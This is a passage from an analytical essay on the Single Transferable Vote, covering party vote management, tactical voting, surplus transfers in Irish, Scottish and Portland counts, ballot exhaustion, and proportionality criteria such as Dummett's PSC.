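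Parties usually divide the constituency geographically. In Galway East in 1997, Fine Gael asked voters north of the Dublin–Galway railway to rank Paul Connaughton first and Ulick Burke second, and voters to the south to do the reverse. The party won an extra seat. The areas can be unequal. In Sligo-Leitrim, Fianna Fáil won one of three seats in 1973 with 50.6 percent of the vote. In 1977 it gave its stronger candidate, Raymond McSharry, about twice as much territory as his running mate, and won two seats with 48.0 percent.

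Candidates have good reason to resist giving up first preferences, because a front-runner who does so may lose. This happened to Michael Creed of Fine Gael in Cork North-West in 2002, when his party's plan went wrong. In Mayo that year, supporters of two Fianna Fáil candidates fought over who had the right to collect money outside a church gate.

In the 2007 general election, Fianna Fáil did the opposite in Dublin Central, the constituency of the prime minister, Bertie Ahern:

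| Fianna Fáil candidate | First preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertie Ahern | 12,734 | elected |
| Mary Fitzpatrick | 1,725 | not elected |
| Cyprian Brady | 939 | elected |

The local party tried to give Ahern as many votes as possible and relied on his surplus to elect a colleague. Early on polling day it distributed 30,000 leaflets asking people to rank Ahern, Brady and Fitzpatrick in that order. Brady received over 1,000 more of Ahern's second preferences than Fitzpatrick did, and won a seat. If votes had moved only when candidates were eliminated, Ahern's ballots would have helped neither Brady nor Fitzpatrick.

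So a lopsided vote can still win two seats under STV, but neutral observers thought the party usually managed this in Dublin Central despite its approach. Michael Gallagher, a political scientist whose accounts Schulze quotes at length, estimated that perfect vote management in 1992 would have won Fianna Fáil nine more seats across the country, Fine Gael two and Labour one. Parties can therefore gain seats by managing their votes, but they often fail to do so.

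Democratic Audit's *Strategy is key in assessing the proportionality of the Single Transferable Vote* (2014) also lists how many candidates to run among the main calculations parties make. Schulze thinks that running too many or too few does less harm under STV than under a single non-transferable vote, because proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) guarantees each party a minimum number of seats.

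American parties tried the same thing. In Cincinnati in 1925, the Republicans divided the city among six candidates for nine seats and won only three. They had overestimated their support, some voters resented the instructions, and the candidates began seeking votes in one another's areas. New York's Democrats seem to have done much better between 1937 and 1945, usually taking about two thirds of the council seats with about half of the first preferences. Schulze credits their strict zones, but an observer quoted by Santucci instead attributed the two or three extra seats the Democrats won in 1937 to exhausted ballots among the opposition.

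### Does the difficulty of the calculation protect the count?

Some scholars think tactical voting under STV is too hard to be worth attempting. In their 1991 paper *Single Transferable Vote Resists Strategic Voting*, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that deciding whether one voter can get a chosen candidate elected is NP-complete, even when there is one seat and the voter knows every other ballot. Nobody knows a method that always finds the answer quickly as the number of candidates grows.

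That result concerns the worst case, which voters and parties rarely face. With five candidates, a computer can quickly test all 325 ways to fill in a ballot. Testing every ballot becomes impractical at around 20 candidates, who can be ranked in more than two billion billion orders. Even then, working out a tactical vote may be hard in some possible elections but not in this year's.

A tactic also doesn't have to be the best one available to be useful. Schulze notes that scholars who consider STV resistant to tactical voting have mostly looked at tactics familiar from single-seat elections. To free ride, a voter needs only a reasonable belief that their favourite is safe, which a poll or the last election can provide. To manage its votes, a party needs a map and an estimate of its support.

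Where the figures are available, small changes can be enough to change the result. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) describes a two-seat election with 100 voters in which A has 30 first preferences, B 25, C 23 and D 22. D is eliminated first, and A and C win. B could win a seat by gaining at least 6 more first preferences, but two extra ballots for D would also elect B, because C would then be in last place and 15 of C's ballots would go to B.

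Not knowing exactly how others will vote protects against tactical voting better than the difficulty of calculating a tactical vote does. A campaign that sent two votes to D based on a poll with a three-point margin of error might just as easily harm its own candidate as help them.

### How often voters do it

Schulze looked for evidence of Woodall's tactic in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He published the first results in the journal Voting matters (2004) and later extended them to eight city council and school committee elections between 1999 and 2005. Cambridge lets voters write in any name, so a voter using the tactic would do best to give first place to a write-in with no chance of winning. In each election, between 6 and 24 of at least 15,000 voters, or about one in a thousand, ranked a write-in first and then at least two other candidates. These voters showed no particular preference for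 the candidates who won early.

If voters were using the tactic, those who voted for very weak candidates would rank a safe winner second unusually often. Schulze also found that they did not. In the 1999 council election, 2 of Christenson's 28 voters gave their second preference to Galluccio, who won at once, compared with 296 of the 805 who voted for Goodwin, a stronger candidate.

Hylland's tactic is much harder to detect, because a ballot that leaves out a sure winner looks the same whether the voter was being tactical or disliked the candidate. Schulze says he knows of no empirical study of how many voters free ride or whether free riding explains why popular candidates get fewer first preferences than expected. But he concludes from historical accounts that voters often use Hylland's tactic. In Canadian cities with yearly elections, first preferences were concentrated on about one more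 candidate than there were seats, and the leaders on first preferences usually won. In Hamilton, Ohio, the surpluses of popular councillors appeared to shrink over 17 elections. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 1919, a respected commissioner, Albert Todd, came eleventh on first preferences with 3.4 percent but won the last of the seven seats on later choices. A contemporary thought voters had taken his re-election for granted.

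The Canadian evidence is weak, since the candidates with the most first preferences usually win under STV even if everyone votes honestly. The Kalamazoo story is more persuasive, but it is one observer's guess about why people voted as they did.

Vote totals from Cambridge suggest that many of Galluccio's supporters did not vote tactically. He won more than a quota of first preferences in all four council elections that Schulze studied. In 2001 he had 3,230 against a quota of 1,713, so nearly half of his supporters could have ranked somebody else first without endangering his election. His surplus then fell to 985 in 2003 and 394 in 2005, but the ballots don't show whether his supporters were learning to rank others first or he was just becoming less popular.

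## Is a vote beyond the quota really wasted, and how much does it matter?

Surpluses vary even more from place to place than Galluccio's did between Cambridge elections. Some STV counts start with more than a quarter of all votes beyond the quota, and others start with none.

### How large the surpluses are

| Election | Seats | Quota | First-round surplus | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
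| Stranraer and the Rhins, Scotland, 2017 | 4 | 1,055 | 1,518 | 28.8% |
| North Ayrshire, ward 8, Scotland, 2022 | 3 | 1,007 | 552 | 13.7% |
| East Ayrshire, ward 5, Scotland, 2012 | 3 | 833 | 417 | 12.5% |
| Portland, Oregon, District 4, 2026 | 3 | 18,970 | 3,782 | 5.0% |
| Portland, Oregon, District 3, 2026 | 3 | 21,223 | 1,573 | 1.9% |
| Portland, Oregon, four districts, 2024 | 3 each | 10,718 to 21,129 | 0 | 0% |

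*Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* reports the Stranraer count, and *New Fairness Criteria for Truncated Ballots in Multi-Winner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune, 2024) reports the two Ayrshire counts. Both papers use these wards to illustrate odd results, so the wards may not be typical. The 2024 Portland figures come from the City of Portland's *Certify abstract of votes cast, candidates elected, and measures approved*. The 2026 figures are calculated from the certified ballots in Portland Civic Lab's *How Portland ranked its council candidates in 2026* (2026), with the quota set at a quarter of the ballots plus one.

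In 2024 between 16 and 30 candidates stood in each Portland district, and first choices were spread so widely that nobody reached the quota in the first round. By 2026 the six winners in Districts 3 and 4 were sitting councillors, and five of them passed the quota in the first round.

A large surplus can't always be transferred in full. In Stranraer, Willie Scobie had 870 votes more than the quota and Andrew Giusti had 648. Only 960 of these 1,518 votes reached another candidate, because the voters behind the other 558 had ranked nobody else still in the race. The transfers more than doubled Tommy Sloan's total, from 312 to 662, and Sloan won one of the four seats. Sloan was already fourth on first preferences, but might still have lost the seat under elimination alone, because the four candidates behind had 565 votes between them, which could have combined behind one of them.

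### A seat missed by 3.5 votes

In the East Ayrshire ward, Labour ran Knapp and Scott, and the SNP ran Todd and Ross:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp (Labour) | 1,250 | 833 | 833 | 833 |
| Todd (SNP) | 791 | 814.4 | 822.7 | 949.7 |
| Ross (SNP) | 735 | 759.4 | 789.4 | 924.4 |
| Scott (Labour) | 417 | 743.9 | 785.9 | out |
| Holden (Conservative) | 135 | 138.7 | out | out |
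| No candidate left | 0 | 38.6 | 97.0 | 620.9 |

Knapp won on the first count with a surplus of 417 votes, so each of Knapp's 1,250 ballots transferred at 417/1,250 of a vote, or about 0.33. Judging from the totals, about 980 of those ballots named Scott next, 143 named an SNP candidate, 11 named Holden and 116 named nobody else. Scott gained 327 votes and came within 16 of Ross. Holden was eliminated next, and Scott gained more from Holden's voters than Ross did, but still lost to Ross by 3.5 votes.

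Labour's candidates together had 1,667 first preferences, just over half of all votes and one more than two quotas. If all those voters had ranked both Labour candidates above everyone else, PSC would have guaranteed Labour two seats. Instead, Labour won one seat and the SNP won two with 46 percent. Scott would have outlasted Ross if eleven of the 116 Knapp voters who named nobody else had ranked Scott second.

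The surplus made Scott a serious contender, but elimination alone would have elected the same three people. Without the surplus, Scott could have had at most 552 votes, even with all of Holden's, against 735 for Ross.

Graham-Squire and colleagues then removed 20 ballots that ranked only Holden. The quota drops to 828, Knapp's surplus rises to 422, and the surplus now decides a seat, with Scott beating Ross by 789.9 to 789.6.

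The North Ayrshire count was another near miss. The SNP's Burns passed on a surplus of 463 votes, which lifted another SNP candidate, Johnson, from 323 votes to 696.5. Johnson eventually lost the last seat to a Conservative by 40 votes.

### How often a surplus chooses the winner

I found no published figure for how often surplus transfers change who wins, so the evidence for now is indirect. Scotland's ballots are public, so someone could calculate the figure by counting them with and without the transfers.

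It certainly happens, as in Dublin Central in 2007, when Bertie Ahern's surplus helped to elect Cyprian Brady.

In Portland the effect looks small so far. *How District 4 was won* (2026), from the local newsletter Rose City Reform, traces the surpluses in that district's 2024 count. Olivia Clark missed the quota by 42 votes in the first round and passed it in round 7 with a surplus of 2. Mitch Green had a surplus of nearly 1,000, but only in round 29 of 31, when most of the next choices on Green's ballots were no longer in the running. Eric Zimmerman's surplus of 1,052 came last, when no candidates were left to receive it.

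Zimmerman beat Eli Arnold for the third seat by 874 votes. If most of Green's surplus could not be transferred, the rest was too small to explain that lead. Rose City Reform attributes the lead to ballots from three eliminated progressives, which gave Zimmerman about 2,600 votes and Arnold about 1,600.

A surplus is more likely to have mattered in District 1 in 2024. Candace Avalos won the first seat, and EVIC, an election research centre at Reed College, reported from early returns that her surplus went to both of the other eventual winners, Loretta Smith and Jamie Dunphy. Dunphy beat Terrence Hayes by 809 votes, so his seat could have depended on the size of that surplus and how it was split.

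In each district in 2026, the three candidates with the most first choices won. All three District 3 winners passed the quota in the first round, so no seat was left for their surpluses to affect. In District 4, Zimmerman began 6,735 votes ahead of the nearest rival, and the two surpluses totaled only 3,782.

*Proportionality in Practice* (2025) reports that the sequential rule violated PSC in only nine of the 1,070 Scottish elections that McCune and colleagues recounted, although it changed the winners in 485. In all but 42 of the 1,070 elections, at least a quarter of all possible sets of winners would have satisfied PSC. The guarantee therefore rules out much less in Scotland than the three-seat example might suggest, probably because parties run few candidates there and 58 percent of ballots rank fewer names than there are seats. Most of the difference between STV and the majority rule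 in those wards is in seats that PSC leaves open.

### How many votes elect somebody

Reisman (2026), in *Ranked choice voting fosters more voter voice in Multnomah County and Portland*, reports that at least 75 percent of voters in each of the 2026 council races elected a candidate of their choice. Any three winners would produce that minimum, because three quotas make up 75 percent of the votes. The share of voters who ranked a winner first is more informative. It was 77 percent in District 3 and 73 percent in District 4.

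In Scotland, 27.9 percent of ballots exhaust before the end of the count, but only 7.1 percent of the total voting weight is lost, because most of these ballots have already helped elect someone and lose only the fraction of a vote they still carry. Only 2.4 percent of ballots both exhaust and have no winner among the voter's top choices (counting as many choices as there are seats). *Ballot Exhaustion* finds a similar loss of weight, 6.6 percent, in 477 council elections in New South Wales, where voters must rank a minimum number of candidates.

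The 7.1 percent does not include votes still held by the last loser. In the three Scottish wards in the first table, 77 to 81 percent of the voting weight ended up with a winner.

The evidence from Ireland is thinner because it publishes only the totals for each round, not the ballots. *Ballot Exhaustion* cites a study by Endersby and Towle, which used those totals and found that a noticeable number of votes were "not applied effectively to any candidate". More votes dropped out in the later rounds, when the count depends most on lower preferences.

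With three or four seats, no method can do much better than this. The dispute about surpluses is over whether a winner should keep all the votes that reach them.

### Mill, Hare and Dummett

John Stuart Mill supported Thomas Hare's scheme in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He objected that when only local majorities elect members, the voters they outvote have nobody to speak for them. A law may then pass with the support of only about 26 percent of voters, if 51 percent of them choose the members and 51 percent of the members vote for it. Mill wanted every member to represent a group of voters who had all chosen that member, and Hare's quota and transfers were a way to form such groups.

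The same idea guided the schoolmaster Thomas Wright Hill. Mollison (2023), in *Fair votes in practice*, suggests that Hill first thought of it when his pupils were choosing a committee. The pupils would stand in groups of equal size, each with one representative. If a group was too large, its extra members, like surplus votes, would move to other groups, and a group that was too small would break up.

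Morton bases the argument on equal value. If a winner keeps more than a quota, too few ballots remain to fill the other seats on equal terms. In the three-seat example, 54 voters would elect one member, while D would need only 22 votes and E only 18.

Michael Dummett's argument, which PSC turns into a test, is about groups instead of individual voters, so it can differ from Mill and Hare's on what counts as waste. In the three-seat example, B's last 8 votes elected nobody, which Mill and Hare would have wanted to avoid if possible. The result still satisfies PSC, because the 60 voters hold two quotas and won two seats. Dummett also didn't think STV was the best way to protect solid coalitions. He preferred his own method, which first gives these coalitions their seats and then fills the rest by awarding points for each ranking.

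### Voters who already have their favourite

A's supporters got the person they wanted most, so it may seem greedy for them to ask for B as well. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, one of the methods that Graham-Squire and colleagues tested, reflects this view. It scores each possible council only by how highly each voter ranks their favorite member of it.

With five candidates, a first choice earns 4 points and a second choice 3. In the three-seat example, A, D and E score 394 and A, B and D score 380, so the rule elects A, D and E, the same council that elimination alone produces. This result is by design, because once A has a seat, adding one of A's allies raises the score very little, while adding E pleases 18 more voters.

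That makes sense if a member's job is to speak for voters or help them with problems. But a council also makes decisions, and on this council the 60 voters would have their favourite member and lose every divided vote. They would also have two seats instead of one if 15 of them had hidden their support for A, and hiding support is a poor reason for a group to get another seat.

STV does take account of the fact that A's voters already have A, because it passes their ballots on at a reduced value.

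The objection is right about voters who want nobody else. About 14 percent of Scottish ballots rank only one candidate, and when such a ballot is part of a surplus, the voter loses nothing because they ranked nobody else. The same may be true of many of the 558 surplus votes in Stranraer that did not transfer, although some of those voters had probably ranked candidates who were already elected.

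### Mandates and double votes

Under STV, the first-round totals stay on the public record, so everyone can see that Knapp had 1,250 votes and Scott 417. This answers the objection that a huge vote is a mandate and that spreading it among allies hides how popular the winner was. Rankings can also show differences in support that first choices don't. The three winners in Portland's District 3 finished within 485 first choices of one another, but Portland Civic Lab counted 26,895 second choices for Tiffany Koyama Lane and only 10,719 for Steve Novick.

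STV may reduce a visible mandate in a different way, by giving voters a reason to rank a safe favourite lower. Keeping the surplus with the winner doesn't give them more power. If a big vote ought to bring more power, weighted votes in the chamber would do that.

Some critics also say that transfers give the winner's supporters two votes. Mollison replies that each voter has exactly one vote, which the count may divide among several candidates. For example, the one vote on a ballot that goes straight from A to B is split into 0.48 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.12 left over when B wins.

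The complaint does apply to the sequential rule, and sometimes to the Australian Senate's unweighted transfers.

### Cost and clarity

South Australia's government wanted to drop STV partly to make the count simpler and faster. Speed is a weak reason to drop it where computers count the votes. Reisman reports that election officials in Multnomah County, which covers most of Portland, released round-by-round results within 15 minutes of the polls closing. The county later published every voter's anonymized ranking, and Portland Civic Lab's recount matched the official result in every round.

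Hand counts take more work. Mollison points out that even with Meek's method, each voter can use the final keep values to work out exactly where their vote went.

The complaint that STV can behave in ways voters would find baffling is harder to answer. In East Ayrshire, 20 voters who had expressed no opinion about Labour or the SNP determined which of them won the last seat, because their ballots raised the quota by five votes. Graham-Squire and colleagues found that removing ballots that rank only losers would change the winners in about 2 percent of Scottish elections under Meek's method and 5 percent under the expanding approvals rule. The Chamberlin–Courant rule never has this problem, but it would let 40 voters outvote 60 in the three-seat example.

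### Should a majority win everything?

Supporters of the sequential rule think the majority should have the third seat too. Scriven and Kohli (2026), in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*, call the strict version of this view the fixed majority criterion. Under this criterion, when more than half the voters agree on their top candidates, and there are exactly enough of these candidates to fill the council, they must all win. In the three-seat example, A, B and C must win, but PSC requires D or E to have a seat, so no council can satisfy both.

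Scriven and Kohli describe such rules by the share of voters who must agree and the share of seats they can then claim. They also work out which promises a council can always keep. A three-seat council can promise one seat to any group that agrees on a first choice and contains more than a quarter of the voters. It can promise two or three seats only to groups of more than half, because two smaller groups might together claim more seats than there are. Droop used the same limit of a quarter to set the quota.

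Their version of Dummett's criterion is narrower than PSC, though, because it protects a group with two quotas only if its members agree on exactly two top candidates. The 60 voters hold two quotas but agree on three candidates, so this version guarantees only A's seat and would allow a council of A, D and E.

A second set of tests asks whether a large enough group would prefer some losing candidate to several of the winners. The table applies three of them to the three-seat example:

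| Test | A, D, E | A, B, D | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of 26 voters prefers a loser to all three winners | passes | passes | fails |
| No group of 50 voters prefers a loser to two of the winners | fails | passes | passes |
| No group of 50 voters prefers a loser to any winner | fails | fails | passes |

The first test is a proportional one called local stability. Electing A, B and C fails it because 40 voters would rather have D than any of them. But electing A, D and E passes, because only 4 voters prefer B to A. A test that checks only whether voters have somebody they like can miss a wasted surplus.

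Only the Condorcet committee of A, B and C passes the last test, strong Gehrlein stability, which is the majority ideal. The middle test is halfway between the two ideals on Scriven and Kohli's scale. The council of A, D and E fails it because 60 voters prefer B to both D and E. Of these three councils, only STV's choice of A, B and D passes both of the first two tests.

Under STV with an odd number of seats and an exact quota, a solid coalition of more than half the voters always has enough quotas to win more than half the seats. With three seats, for example, the quota is 25 percent, so 51 percent of the votes makes just over two quotas. This isn't guaranteed when the number of seats is even. With four seats, the quota is 20 percent, so the same 51 percent makes only about two and a half quotas and may win just two seats.

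Scriven and Kohli also examine majority jackpots, used in Italy, San Marino and Armenia, which guarantee one party a majority of the seats even if its share of the vote doesn't earn one. Supporters argue that proportional parliaments can be unstable, with frequent elections that return much the same result, and that a small bonus for the largest party produces steadier governments with little loss of fairness. This argument applies less to a city council whose members don't have to keep a government in office.

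In East Ayrshire, a rule that gave the majority party two of the three seats would have elected Scott, because Labour had 50.1 percent of first preferences. But it would have treated every vote for Knapp as a vote for Labour. About 270 of Knapp's 1,250 supporters did not rank Scott second, and 143 of them put an SNP candidate there instead.
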